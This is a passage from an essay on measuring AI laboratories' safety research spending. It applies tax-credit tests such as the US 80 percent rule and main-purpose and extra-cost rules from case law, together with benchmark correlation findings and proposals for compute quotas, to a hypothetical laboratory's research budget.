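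Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, legal scholars at the University of Alabama, propose a broader scheme in *Racing to Safety*, published in the SMU Law Review in 2026. They argue that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, though this estimate depends on where one draws the boundary between the two. Their scheme combines a special credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and public safety programmes funded by taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft, listed the spending that would qualify, including staff training in secure design, alignment research to make systems behave as intended, testing against malicious attacks, and interpretability. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel preferred to begin with broad but verifiable categories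 and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measurements would favour capability research.

Under those categories, too, the laboratory could claim all of project B, because a model that follows instructions behaves as intended. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls the difficulty of telling safety investment from capability development the most serious objection to such subsidies. He replies that he and Eyal-Cohen designed attestation and audit procedures with this problem in mind. He also thinks developers already have enough incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy.

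That second answer is persuasive about diverting money, but a company can relabel its work without diverting any. The laboratory has already decided to spend 20 million dollars on instructions. Describing that work as alignment would require some paperwork and bring in 5 million dollars at a 25 percent rate.

Arbel takes the 1983 Orphan Drug Act as his model. It gave drug companies tax credits for developing treatments for rare diseases, and hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. Officials can establish that a disease is rare by counting patients, without examining a company's motives, but no such count exists for AI safety. The proposals for customer incentives and for recovering tax benefits avoid this problem because they depend on whether a finished system meets a standard or causes harm. But they reward or punish results, so they would not show how much a developer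 spent on safety research.

The broadest definition comes from scientists setting research priorities. More than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government safety institutes, contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They limit its scope to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leave out policy research. They divide the work into four areas:

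- Risk assessment covers tests of AI systems, studies of their effects on society, and assessments of whether people could lose control of them.
- Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it to that specification, and verifying the result.
- Control covers monitoring systems in use and intervening when they go wrong.
- Societal resilience, which became a separate area in 2026, covers preparing for failures and misuse, including monitoring AI use across society and responding to incidents.

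The contributors did not write their research agenda for accountants. The word "merely" allows work that makes a model both more trustworthy and more powerful to count as safety research. Their glossary defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, which would again cover all of project B. They also describe the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as a leading obstacle to commercial adoption. A developer that makes its agents more reliable is therefore both doing safety research under this agenda and improving its product.

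Another idea in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's report may be more useful for drawing a boundary. The report identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers can share with rivals at little risk to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. A developer's willingness to share a result is some evidence that the result has little commercial value, and an auditor can observe that willingness more easily than a motive. A developer might share tests for whether a model helps with weapons, but would be much less willing to share the method that makes its model the best at following instructions.

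### Using benchmarks to test for purpose

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the draft that Narotzki reviewed, Arbel (2025) suggested that tax officials could use industry benchmarks to recognise genuine safety work. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far such benchmarks can be trusted for this purpose. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

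They first measured general capability. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

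Ren and colleagues next ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings match exactly, and minus 100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated any correlation below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

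| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
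| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | -31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | -66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | -87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely rose with general capability, so a developer could do better on those by training a larger model. The scores also rose with the computing used in training, with a correlation of 79.8 percent for MT-Bench. Some benchmarks had strongly negative correlations with capability, meaning that more capable models did worse. For example, their greater knowledge of biology made them more useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

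Using these results to divide project B would give roughly the same split an engineer would make. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, so gains from the 20 million dollars for instructions would look like capability gains. The effects of the 12 million for refusals would show up on tests of jailbreak resistance, where more capable models had no advantage. The 28 million that nobody can separate would affect both kinds of score.

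A tax authority would still struggle to use such correlations as an eligibility test, because they describe benchmarks and many safety projects have none. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research since it lacked well-established benchmarks, so the interpretability study in project A, the least disputed safety work in the ledger, would have no score.

The result can also depend on which measure a company picks. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1 percent. The two differ because the Brier score also reflects accuracy. The bias benchmark BBQ gave a similar result. Its questions that leave out necessary information had a -37.3 percent correlation with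 capability, and those that supply it had a 76.8 percent correlation. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind had reported results on the second kind as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included those questions only for contrast.

The 40 percent line is also imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40 percent measured across 26 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 70 percent. Even that range may be too narrow, because several of the models came from the same developers and had similar designs. The correlations may also change over time. If every developer adopts a new defence against jailbreaks and the most capable models apply it best, jailbreak resistance will start to correlate with capability, and research that used to qualify might no longer do so.

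A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability suggests that the problem it measures will shrink as models improve, and Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. That may be good advice for choosing research, but a company that pays to make today's model more truthful has still reduced a present harm. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A company could design a test unrelated to either capability or safety.

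A narrower use seems more workable. An auditor could ask the laboratory to score one model on safety and capability before and after a project. If refusals improved and capability stayed the same, the claim that the project was safety research would be credible. If capability rose and the safety scores improved only as much as capability would predict, the laboratory would have to explain why the work counted as safety research. Researchers already have a norm of holding the model constant, but Ren and colleagues say researchers often ignore it once a benchmark becomes popular. An auditor with the power to refuse a claim could enforce the norm better, at least for projects that have a suitable benchmark.

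### Counting only what developers publish

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes to avoid the purpose test almost entirely. One of its options for slowing the development of the most advanced AI is for the US government to require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because the companies know far more than the regulator and most research is probably a mixture. It would therefore count compute as safety compute if the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. Compute that a company gives to outside safety non-profits would also count.

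The publication rule relies on the company's own interests. Suppose a company spends 10 million dollars of compute to develop a better training method, and keeping the method secret would give it a lead over its rivals worth 30 million. If the company could declare the work to be safety research without publishing it, it would keep the lead and also meet 10 million dollars of its safety requirement. If it had to publish the method to count the work, its rivals would get for free what it had paid 10 million to develop, and the lead would disappear. It would do better to develop the method within its capability allowance and use the safety compute for work it does not mind sharing. A regulator would only have to check what the company had published.

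Haykel's tax credit also requires publication, but in a weaker form. Developers would publish findings, not necessarily code, and only for work that already fits one of the eight areas. The laboratory could publish a paper describing the general method of project B and withhold the details that make it valuable. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, it would have to publish the training code and results for any work it counted. It might agree to publish these for the refusal training but not for the instructions, and that choice would separate the two purposes.

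Publication would deter some developers less than others. A company that already publishes its methods would lose nothing by counting capability research as safety. A company with far more chips than its rivals might still benefit from a method after publishing it, because it could apply the method on a larger scale. In both cases the rule would count capability work as safety, though the public would at least see the work.

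A more serious problem, which the AI Futures Project concedes, is that companies required to publish everything might keep their best production code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. Researchers would then study older or simplified systems, and their findings might not apply to the models that matter most. Stricter publication makes the rule easier to enforce but can make the research less useful. Some safety work is also risky to publish. The new tests in project C could show attackers which dangerous abilities to look for, and the classifier code in project D could help them evade the classifier.

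The authors are unsure of the best design and suggest a gradual start:

1. The government would set a low minimum, such as 5 percent of compute, so that little would be lost even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability.
2. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code except for approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
3. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any capability progress.
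4. Once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to something like 25 percent.

The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative that it considers competitive. Companies would keep their safety research private, and outside auditors would check that it was safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its main models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. Researchers could then work on the company's best systems, but the auditors would again have to judge the purpose of the research.

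### Safety research that also advances capability

Honest safety research can still make a developer's models more capable. The AI Futures Project allows for this in its forecasts by assuming that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability. Companies would have only 5 percent left for capability itself, so this would double their effective capability effort.

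Gan examines how such spillovers affect a regulator's choices. In his model, a laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from assumed shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability research speeds up with more compute, but less than proportionally, so halving its share reduces the pace to about 71 percent of its original level. The regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting the loss of services to customers and the delay to new capabilities. The regulator must set the shares before knowing how well safety research works.

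Gan compares these fixed shares with the ones a fully informed regulator would choose. In the cases he tested, committing early does little harm as long as safety research produces only safety. Spillovers matter more because they change how much is lost by following a rule. A regulator that learns about them may find a different division of compute acceptable.

Adding the one-fifth assumption to Gan's formula gives a rough idea of the effect, although he models spillovers differently. Suppose the regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent. If the extra compute comes from capability research, progress slows by about 17 percent, compared with 23 percent without spillover. If it comes from customers, progress speeds up by about 4 percent, so a rule meant to make development safer would also bring more powerful models sooner. The safety benefit might still be worth it, but the regulator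 would need to estimate the spillover to know. Starting with a small published share would help, because outside researchers could see which results had improved capability before the government raised the minimum.

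## The unit that is tested: project, component and the 80 percent rule

Before officials can judge whether work is research, or whether it serves safety, they have to decide how much of it to judge at once. That decision can change a safety figure as much as the definition does. Suppose a rule credits a unit of work in full if more than half of its cost serves safety, and otherwise credits nothing. The example laboratory has 470 million dollars of research, and at most 68 million of it serves safety, including all 28 million of the inseparable work in project B. If officials judge the whole laboratory at once, it gets no credit. If they judge each project, it gets 20 million for projects A, C and D, or 80 million if they accept that the inseparable work brings project B's safety share above half. If they judge each separable part, it gets 40 million.

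### Projects and business components

The OECD's unit is the research project, which its Frascati Manual defines as a set of activities organised and managed for a specific purpose, with its own objectives and expected outcomes. Companies usually have to report only totals in surveys, so in practice each company decides where one project ends and the next begins.

Under the British guidelines, a project consists of all the activities that together serve to resolve the uncertainty, including any sub-projects. It may be part of a larger commercial project, but that does not make the rest of the commercial project research. For example, a laboratory's launch of a new assistant includes an app, a pricing plan, an advertising campaign and perhaps a new way of training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Only the work needed to find out whether the new training works belongs to the research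 project.

In the United States, the unit tested is the business component, which is the thing the company wants to make or improve. A component can be as large as a ship. The regulation in the eCFR also separates a product from the process of producing it, and research on one cannot help the other qualify. For an AI laboratory, the model would be a product and the training method a process. Finding a way to train the same model with half the chips would be research on the process alone.

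### How the 80 percent fraction works

A company applies the last of the four American tests, the 80 percent test, in steps:

1. It names the business component.
2. It adds up its research activities on that component. These are investigative activities whose costs the tax code lets a company treat as research spending, and they exclude ordinary production, routine testing and adaptation for one customer. This sum goes below the line.
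3. It picks out the activities that were elements of a process of experimentation, in which the company identifies an uncertainty and one or more alternatives that might remove it, and then evaluates them by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. Their sum goes above the line.
4. It divides the upper figure by the lower. If the result is at least 80 percent, everything below the line qualifies, including the part that was not experimentation.
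5. If the result is lower, it repeats the tests on the most significant part of the component, then on smaller parts, until one passes or the most basic element fails.

The fifth step is the shrinking-back rule. The company may measure the fraction by cost or on another reasonable basis, as long as it does so consistently.

In the regulation's example of a car maker that lowers a hood to save fuel, designing and testing alternatives makes up 85 percent of the activities. The other 15 percent involves no evaluation of alternatives, but it also qualifies if it is research in the looser sense of step 2. In another example, a manufacturer installs a company-wide software system and spends most of its effort choosing among standard templates, so the project as a whole fails the 80 percent test. The smaller piece of software that keeps data synchronised between the old and new systems passes, because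 the manufacturer tests several newly designed algorithms for it.

Suppose a laboratory spends 10 million dollars on research for a classifier. If 8.5 million goes on comparing designs, all 10 million counts. If only 7.5 million does, the classifier as a whole fails the 80 percent test, and the laboratory has to look for a part that passes. Suppose the module that detects requests for weapons advice cost 5 million, of which 4.5 million, or 90 percent, went on comparing designs. The laboratory can then claim 5 million, half of what it could have claimed if it had spent 1 million more of the 10 million on comparing designs.

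Shrinking back can only help the company. Under the regulation, it is not itself a reason to exclude activities, so the IRS cannot use it to remove the weakest fifth of a component that has passed.

### The flour mill that named no component

Siemer Milling, an Illinois wheat flour company, claimed credits of $122,424 and $116,246 for its tax years ending in May 2011 and May 2012, based on seven projects. In one, it heated flour in different ways to make cake flour without chlorine, low-bacteria flour without chemicals, and natural replacements for modified starches. In the others, it introduced ozone into milling, toasted wheat and bran, tried to grind an ultrafine whole wheat flour, put moisture back into finished flour, ran a new kind of mill called a Pulsewave machine, and tested new varieties of wheat.

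In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), Judge Buch ruled against the company on all seven components, but he rejected several of the IRS's general arguments. The company did not need staff with engineering degrees, and it could face the same uncertainty for more than one year. It also did not matter that its witness had called the components processes while its lawyers called some of them products, or that its accountants had originally listed more components than it defended at trial. Companies therefore have some freedom in describing what they were trying to improve.

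In its wheat varieties project, Siemer collected samples from breeders, milled them and measured the results, but Buch found that it was only establishing what was available. The project failed the business component test because Siemer was not trying to develop a product or process. It also failed the experimentation test, because Buch saw the work as closer to evaluating products already on the market. An AI laboratory that measured how rivals' models respond to dangerous requests, with no plan to change its own model or its tests, would have the same difficulty.

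The other six projects had a component, but they also failed the experimentation test. Siemer had described the steps it took without showing how it formed a hypothesis, tested it and revised it in light of the results. It therefore could not show that experimentation made up 80 percent of the activities on any of these projects. In its brief, Siemer recited the shrinking-back rule without saying how it applied to any project, and Buch declined to apply it for the company because he thought the claims would fail anyway.

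### The ship that was mostly new

Little Sandy Coal owned a shipyard in southern Indiana. In the tax year ending June 2014, it claimed the research tax credit for 11 vessels of kinds the yard had never built before. The appeal focused on two, a tanker barge and a dry dock (a vessel that partly submerges and then lifts a ship out of the water). For the tanker, the company claimed $2.5 million in production wages and $3.9 million in supplies.

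The company argued that most of the work on each vessel must have been experimentation because most of the vessel was new. The yard had based the tanker on an earlier barge, and one of its technicians estimated from time records that production workers had spent 87 percent of their time on items that differed from that barge. If the test measured newness, the tanker would have passed the 80 percent threshold.

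In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to use newness to measure the fraction. Judge Brennan (2023) explained that the fraction compares activities, whereas newness describes the physical parts of the ship. The two can differ widely. An engineer may settle the size of an anchor with one calculation and test no alternatives, yet the anchor is new and workers may spend weeks making and fitting it. Meanwhile, a small part of a familiar design can go through months of trials. A trial court in Texas had earlier accepted newness as a measure for an unusually innovative military craft, but Brennan rejected that approach as a shortcut around the regulation.

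Brennan sided with the company on one point. The Tax Court, which heard the case first, had ruled that the work of building a trial model of a product could count in the denominator of the fraction but never in the numerator. Under that rule, the tanker could reach at most 19.6 percent, even if all 609,276 dollars of the office and engineering wages the yard claimed for its 11 vessels had gone to experiments for the tanker. The dry dock could reach 80 percent only if 96 percent of those wages had gone to experiments on it. Brennan objected that this made the result depend on how expensive a model is to build, which would favour makers of plastic forks over makers of cars. He held that building a model can be part of a process of experimentation if the company uses the model to evaluate alternatives.

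This matters for AI research, where building the thing to study is often the largest cost. Suppose that 6 of the 10 million dollars in project A went on training a small model purely so researchers could examine it. Under the Tax Court's approach, project A would score 40 percent and fail the 80 percent test. Under Brennan's approach, the training would also count.

The company still lost because it had not shown that it used either ship in that way. The yard measured how much water the finished tanker displaced, and it partly submerged and raised the dry dock. Brennan considered both tests closer to quality control, because they checked whether the vessels met the customers' specifications and did not test a hypothesis. By the same reasoning, a laboratory does not turn a whole training run into a safety experiment by running safety tests on the finished flagship model.

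Some parts of the vessels might have qualified. The yard had redesigned the tanker's towing bridle and its stern notch, where a tug attaches, and had revised one plate on the dry dock five times. But the company had claimed whole vessels and had not kept adequate records of the work on each part, so neither court could shrink the claim back to those parts. Brennan called this an "all or nothing" strategy and advised other companies to document their research part by part.

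Advisers disagreed about how much the ruling would hurt their clients. The law firm Sidley's *Taxpayer-Favorable Research Tax Credit Opinion Issued in Little Sandy Coal Case* (2023) stressed the reasoning that helped companies, including how the court decided what the fraction contains. The accounting firm EY (2023) warned that the court's more specific definition of "scientific method" might conflict with the regulation, which leaves more to the facts of each case.

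### A 2026 decision about chickens

A Tax Court decision of February 2026 shows how a company can pass the 80 percent test without timesheets, and how much money can depend on how the component is classified. George's, a large American poultry producer, tested feed additives, probiotics and vaccines on flocks that it then sold. The owner and his wife claimed credits for seven trials between 2012 and 2014. The IRS argued that the company was trying to raise the same chicken more cheaply, which would make the component a process. The couple said it was trying to produce a better chicken.

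Judge Greaves (2026), in *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, agreed with the owners. The trials aimed at birds with healthier guts and more uniform size, or birds that needed fewer antibiotics, and he treated these as improvements to the product. If the company had been improving only the process, it could not have claimed what raising the same birds in the usual way would have cost. Since it was improving the product, it could treat the birds as trial models and claim the cost of their feed. One set of trials in 2012 produced 5.1 million dollars of eligible spending, mostly on feed that chickens would need even without a trial.

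The IRS also argued that the owners had failed the 80 percent test because they could not show how many hours employees had spent on the trials. Greaves replied that testimony and records made at the time showed that everything the employees did in the trials was part of the experiment, so the same activities counted in both the numerator and the denominator. He said the shipyard's case was different because the owners, unlike the shipyard, were not relying on newness.

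The company repeated the 2012 treatment in 2013, and it unexpectedly failed. Greaves still refused the credit for 2013 because the 2012 results had already settled whether the treatment worked. The American test therefore applies to a component in a particular year, and a project that qualifies in one year has to qualify again in the next.

The owners asked in general terms to shrink back other trials that failed, but Greaves refused because they had offered no basis for dividing the work. Like Siemer and the shipyard, they had turned to the smaller unit only when the larger one seemed likely to fail. The decision does not bind other judges, but it suggests that a company with a well-defined experiment can meet the 80 percent rule more easily than the shipyard's defeat implied.

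### The ledger under an 80 percent safety test

A safety version of the rule would count a project in full if at least 80 percent of its research spending served safety. If a project failed this test, the laboratory could apply the test to a smaller part of the project.

The American rule shrinks back to a smaller part of the product, which would not work well for an AI model. An engineer can remove a carburettor from an engine and add up what it cost, but a finished model has no separate refusal part, because training it to refuse and training it to follow instructions adjust the same network. A safety rule would have to shrink back to a smaller part of the work, such as a set of training examples or an experiment with its own budget.

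| Project | Research cost (million dollars) | Share that serves safety | Counted after shrinking back (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability study | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| B. Training on human preferences | 60 | 20% to 67% | 12 |
| C. New test methods | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| D. Classifier development | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| E. Flagship training run | 390 | 2% | 8 |
| Total | 470 | | 40 |

Project B fails the 80 percent test even if all 28 million dollars of its inseparable work served safety, because that would bring the safety share to only 40 of its 60 million. Project E also fails, with 8 of 390 million. The laboratory then shrinks project B to the 12 million for refusals and project E to the 8 million for the added safety comparison, and both parts pass because they serve only safety. Safety work then totals 40 million out of 470 million, or 8.5 percent, compared with 17 percent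 when the laboratory counted all of project B.

The rule corrects the figure by removing 48 million dollars from project B and adding 8 million from the training run, which the laboratory had never labelled as safety. It is also harsh on the inseparable work. Some of the work in that 28 million surely reduces harm, but the claimant has the burden of proof, and nobody can show that 80 percent of it does.

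### Choosing units to raise the figure

A developer that knows the 80 percent rule can group its work to benefit from it, because a whole programme counts as safety work if at least 80 percent of it serves safety. The laboratory could combine its 40 million dollars of clear safety research with 10 million of ordinary instruction training and call the result a "trustworthy assistant programme". Exactly 80 percent of the programme would serve safety, so all 50 million would count, and the laboratory's safety share would rise from 8.5 to 10.6 percent.

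The threshold limits the gain from bundling, because a developer can never count more than its real safety spending divided by the threshold. At 80 percent, that allows at most a quarter extra. At 50 percent, the developer could count another 40 million of other work alongside the same 40 million of safety spending, and the share would reach 17 percent. A high threshold with shrinking back therefore allows little overcounting through bundling, while a rule based on the main purpose of each unit could allow a great deal.

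The threshold does not guard against a generous view of what serves safety. If the laboratory persuaded a checker that all the inseparable work served safety, its safety spending would rise to 68 million dollars before any bundling, and bundling could then raise it to 85 million, or 18 percent. The dispute over purpose is worth 28 million here, while bundling the clear safety work could add at most 10 million.

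Teams are easier to rearrange than projects. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of them on its safety team, and moves 20 people who train models to follow instructions onto that team. A survey that counts each person under a primary team, as the Future of Life Institute's does, would show the safety share doubling although everyone was doing the same work as before. An 80 percent test on the team's time would prevent most of this, since a team with 20 full-time safety researchers could include only five others and still pass. A developer can also dispute later which teams a promise covers, as OpenAI did over its 2023 pledge.

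The opposite tactic is to divide the work into small pieces. A laboratory could split its 20 million dollars of instruction training into a hundred jobs and claim the few that mainly taught the model to ask before doing something risky. Those jobs could be real safety work, so the claim may be fair. But the laboratory would do the dividing, it would have no reason to look for capability work hidden inside its safety projects, and a checker would have a hundred descriptions to read. Because shrinking back works only in the claimant's favour, errors would mostly raise the claimed figure.

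One possible defence is to make developers define their units in advance. American tax law does this in a small way. The research credit is harder to get for software mainly for a company's internal use, and whether software falls into that category depends on the company's intent and the circumstances when development begins. If the company later improves the software to sell it, the improvement counts as separate from the original. A safety rule could likewise require a laboratory to list its projects, with their aims and budgets, before each quarter starts, and to treat any later change of aim as a new project.

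Such a list would prevent the laboratory from seeing at the end of the quarter that its safety programme had room for another 10 million dollars of other work and moving those costs in. It would not prevent the laboratory from planning the same bundle beforehand, since the laboratory sets its own budgets. A project's purpose may also change after it starts. A team that begins by training refusals may find that the same method makes the model better at long tasks and spend the rest of its budget on that. A checker would have to apply the 80 percent test again to what the team spent, or the laboratory would get credit for safety work it planned but did not do.

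Fixing the size of the unit would do more than fixing the date. If the rule tested the smallest piece of work with its own aim and budget, and counted only the safety spending in it, the 10 million dollars of instruction training would not count as safety spending just because it was part of a safety programme. The laboratory would also have to recalculate the previous year's figure whenever it regrouped its work, so that a reorganisation could not look like growth in safety spending. This would require more bookkeeping, some of which the American allowance of 20 percent spares companies by letting them avoid separating out minor costs. For a developer that publishes one figure a year and receives no money for it, an allowance of 5 or 10 percent would probably be enough.

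The laboratory cannot determine whether the 28 million dollars in the middle of project B counts as safety spending by choosing a different unit. It can divide that work by week, by team or by batch of training examples, but every piece will still teach the model to be both safer and more useful.

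## Rules for projects with two purposes

Tax officials often deal with costs that serve two purposes, such as the 28 million dollars of shared work in project B. A factory may run an experiment while it fills customers' orders, or a company may write software for both its own staff and the public. Some tax rules put the whole cost under its main purpose. Others count only the extra cost of the research, or allow a fixed percentage of the costs that nobody can separate. For the example laboratory, which spends 470 million dollars on research, these approaches give safety shares of 4.3, 8.5 and 10 percent.

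### Putting the whole cost under its main purpose

In Australia, when work that supports an experiment also makes something the company will sell, a close relation to the experiment is not enough. According to *Factsheet Eligibility of Activities* (2015), a guide to the Australian scheme, such work counts only if the company undertakes it "for the dominant purpose of supporting core R&D activities". The same condition applies to activities that the law excludes from core research, such as routine testing. Suppose a brewery tries a new yeast in a full-size batch that it will bottle and sell. It can count the whole cost of brewing as support if it brewed the batch mainly to test the yeast, but none of that cost if it brewed the batch mainly to fill orders, even though the test could not have taken place without it.

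A dominant purpose need not be the only one. *"Dominant Purpose" test in the R&D Tax Incentive*, by the accounting firm PwC, refers companies to a 1996 tax-avoidance case, Federal Commissioner of Taxation v Spotless Services. Spotless had deposited spare cash with a Cook Islands bank, where it earned less interest but paid less tax. The High Court held that the tax saving was its dominant purpose, meaning its ruling, prevailing or most influential one, even though the company also wanted a return on its money.

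The statute has different wording for core research, which a company must conduct "for the purpose of generating new knowledge". In the dispute over JLSP's contract drug trials, the tribunal had to consider whether that also meant the dominant purpose. It held, according to Swanson Reed, that the purpose has to be the claimant's own. Under a similar safety rule, the developer's own aims would matter, not an outside funder's hopes for the project.

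Under a main-purpose rule, the 382 million dollars for the laboratory's flagship training run don't count as safety spending. The safety comparison in project E depends on the run, but the laboratory trains the model to sell it. If checkers judge each project as a single unit, they also exclude the 8 million for the comparison. Project B doesn't count either, unless the laboratory can show that safety was its main aim. That leaves projects A, C and D, which total 20 million of 470 million dollars, or 4.3 percent. An Australian company could count more by registering the refusal training and the comparison as separate activities, so the low figure comes partly from judging each project as a whole.

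A small disagreement over the shared work in project B could change the laboratory's share from 4.3 to 17 percent. This would happen if a checker measured main purpose by cost and accepted that more than 18 of the 28 million dollars served safety.

Canada applies a main-purpose rule to buildings and equipment. The Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED while Developing an Asset Policy* defines a pilot plant as a production facility that a company develops primarily to carry out research during the facility's useful life. Unlike the OECD's definition, this one covers the plant's whole life, so a company cannot turn an ordinary factory into a pilot plant by experimenting in it for the first six months. A similar safety rule would stop a laboratory from classing a new cluster of chips as safety equipment just because its safety researchers used it first.

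### Union Carbide and the cost of ordinary production

Under an extra-cost rule, a company counts only what it would not have spent without the research. The leading American case concerns the chemical manufacturer Union Carbide, which ran experiments at two working plants in Louisiana in 1994 and 1995 and sold their output.

In one experiment, Union Carbide tested a new compound in furnaces that make ethylene, a raw material for plastics. A carbon deposit called coke builds up inside these furnaces and damages them, so the company twice treated the furnace coils with the compound and then ran production as usual. The compound did not reduce the coke, and the furnaces made a normal amount of ethylene. In another project, the company made polyethylene in 19 production runs with a new catalyst. The runs used less hydrogen than usual but about the same amount of the main ingredients, and the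 company used the resin to fill existing orders.

Union Carbide wanted credit for raw materials and plant operators' wages as well as the extra costs of the tests. According to Mondaq's *US Tax Court Provides Further Guidance on Research Credit Claims*, it claimed a share of all the materials the plants consumed, in proportion to how long the experimental runs had lasted.

Union Carbide had not previously treated these costs as research, leaving them out of its research budget, annual reports and tax returns, according to *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, which Verrilli, Keneally and colleagues submitted to the Supreme Court for the government. The company first claimed them when it petitioned the Tax Court, where it listed 106 projects, and the two sides agreed to try five of the largest as a sample. In 2009 the Tax Court accepted the furnace and catalyst projects as research but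 refused the credit for the raw materials and the operators' wages, because the company would have paid for both anyway. The court regarded the late claim as strong evidence that the company had not needed a tax credit to spend the money.

Union Carbide argued on appeal that its raw materials qualified because the statute gives credit for supplies "used in the conduct of qualified research" and the experiments had used them. In *Union Carbide Corp. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner*, Korman (2012), writing for the Second Circuit, rejected this argument. He read the phrase as a whole and noted that Congress had called the credit one for "increasing research activities". A company would enjoy an "unintended windfall" if it received credit for supplies it would have bought anyway. He also upheld the Tax Court's rejection of a third project, in which the company had not analysed or compared its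 test data.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Union Carbide Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* argues that the materials were necessary for the research because Union Carbide could not test its improvements without running its plants for long periods. That is true, but the company also needed the materials to fill its orders. Similarly, the safety comparison in project E requires the flagship run, but the laboratory would have paid for the run without the comparison.

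The decision is open to doubt. Judge Pooler agreed with the result but thought Congress might well have intended to credit these supplies, given how hard industry had lobbied for the credit. Korman had also deferred to the tax authority's reading of its own regulation, as set out in its brief. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Accounting Today's *Supreme Court Declines Review of Union Carbide R&D Tax Credit Case* reported, but in Kisor v. Wilkie (2019) it narrowed when judges should defer in this way. The National Association of Manufacturers (2026) cites both Kisor and Union Carbide throughout its brief in J.G. Boswell, another Tax Court case.

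The poultry producer in the 2026 George case recovered the cost of feed that its birds would have eaten anyway. Moss Adams' *Tax Court Validates On-Farm R&D, but Denies Credits When Records Fall Short* (2026) explains that the company could resolve its uncertainty only by testing the birds themselves. The judge allowed about $14 million of research expenses over three years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Court Upholds Some Research Expenses for Chicken Producer* (2026).

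The two cases differ mainly because Union Carbide was improving a process, while the poultry company was trying to produce a better bird. An AI laboratory could describe the same work either way. If it said it was testing a safer training method, it could count only the extra cost. If it said it was building a safer model, and it had to train and test the model to find out whether it had succeeded, it could try to claim the cost of the whole run. In project E, the choice of description changes the possible claim by 382 million dollars. A safety rule would have to apply the extra-cost test under either description.

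### Canada's rule for experiments on the production line

Canada distinguishes production that is itself an experiment from ordinary production with an experiment attached. The Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED During Production Runs Policy* (2012) explains in detail how to tell them apart. The agency revised the policy in 2016 to reflect new legislation.

A run is experimental production if the research creates a technical risk to the product or process, usually because the company is working outside its normal ranges and tolerances. The company can count all the costs of the production needed for the experiment, even if it sells the output. In one of the agency's examples, a textile maker modifies a weaving machine to run 50 percent faster and produces 1,000 metres of poor-quality fabric in testing. The fabric costs 35 dollars a metre to make and sells for 15. The company can count the whole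 35,000 dollars and earns a credit of 12,250 dollars, but the agency takes back 1,750 because the company sold the fabric.

If there is no such risk, the company can count only the additional costs. The agency gives the example of three production stages that cost 200,000 dollars with an experiment under way and 160,000 without one. The company can claim the difference of 40,000, made up as follows:

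| Cost | With the experiment (dollars) | Normal production (dollars) | Extra (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Plant workers | 31,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Materials used up or lost | 20,000 | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Materials in the product | 100,000 | 91,000 | 9,000 |
| Overheads | 39,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 |

Under this method, the company does not have to prove that each item passes the extra-cost test on its own, which helps when nobody can isolate the research. But the agency offers the method only as an administrative concession with no basis in law, and the company has to agree to it and give up its right to appeal.

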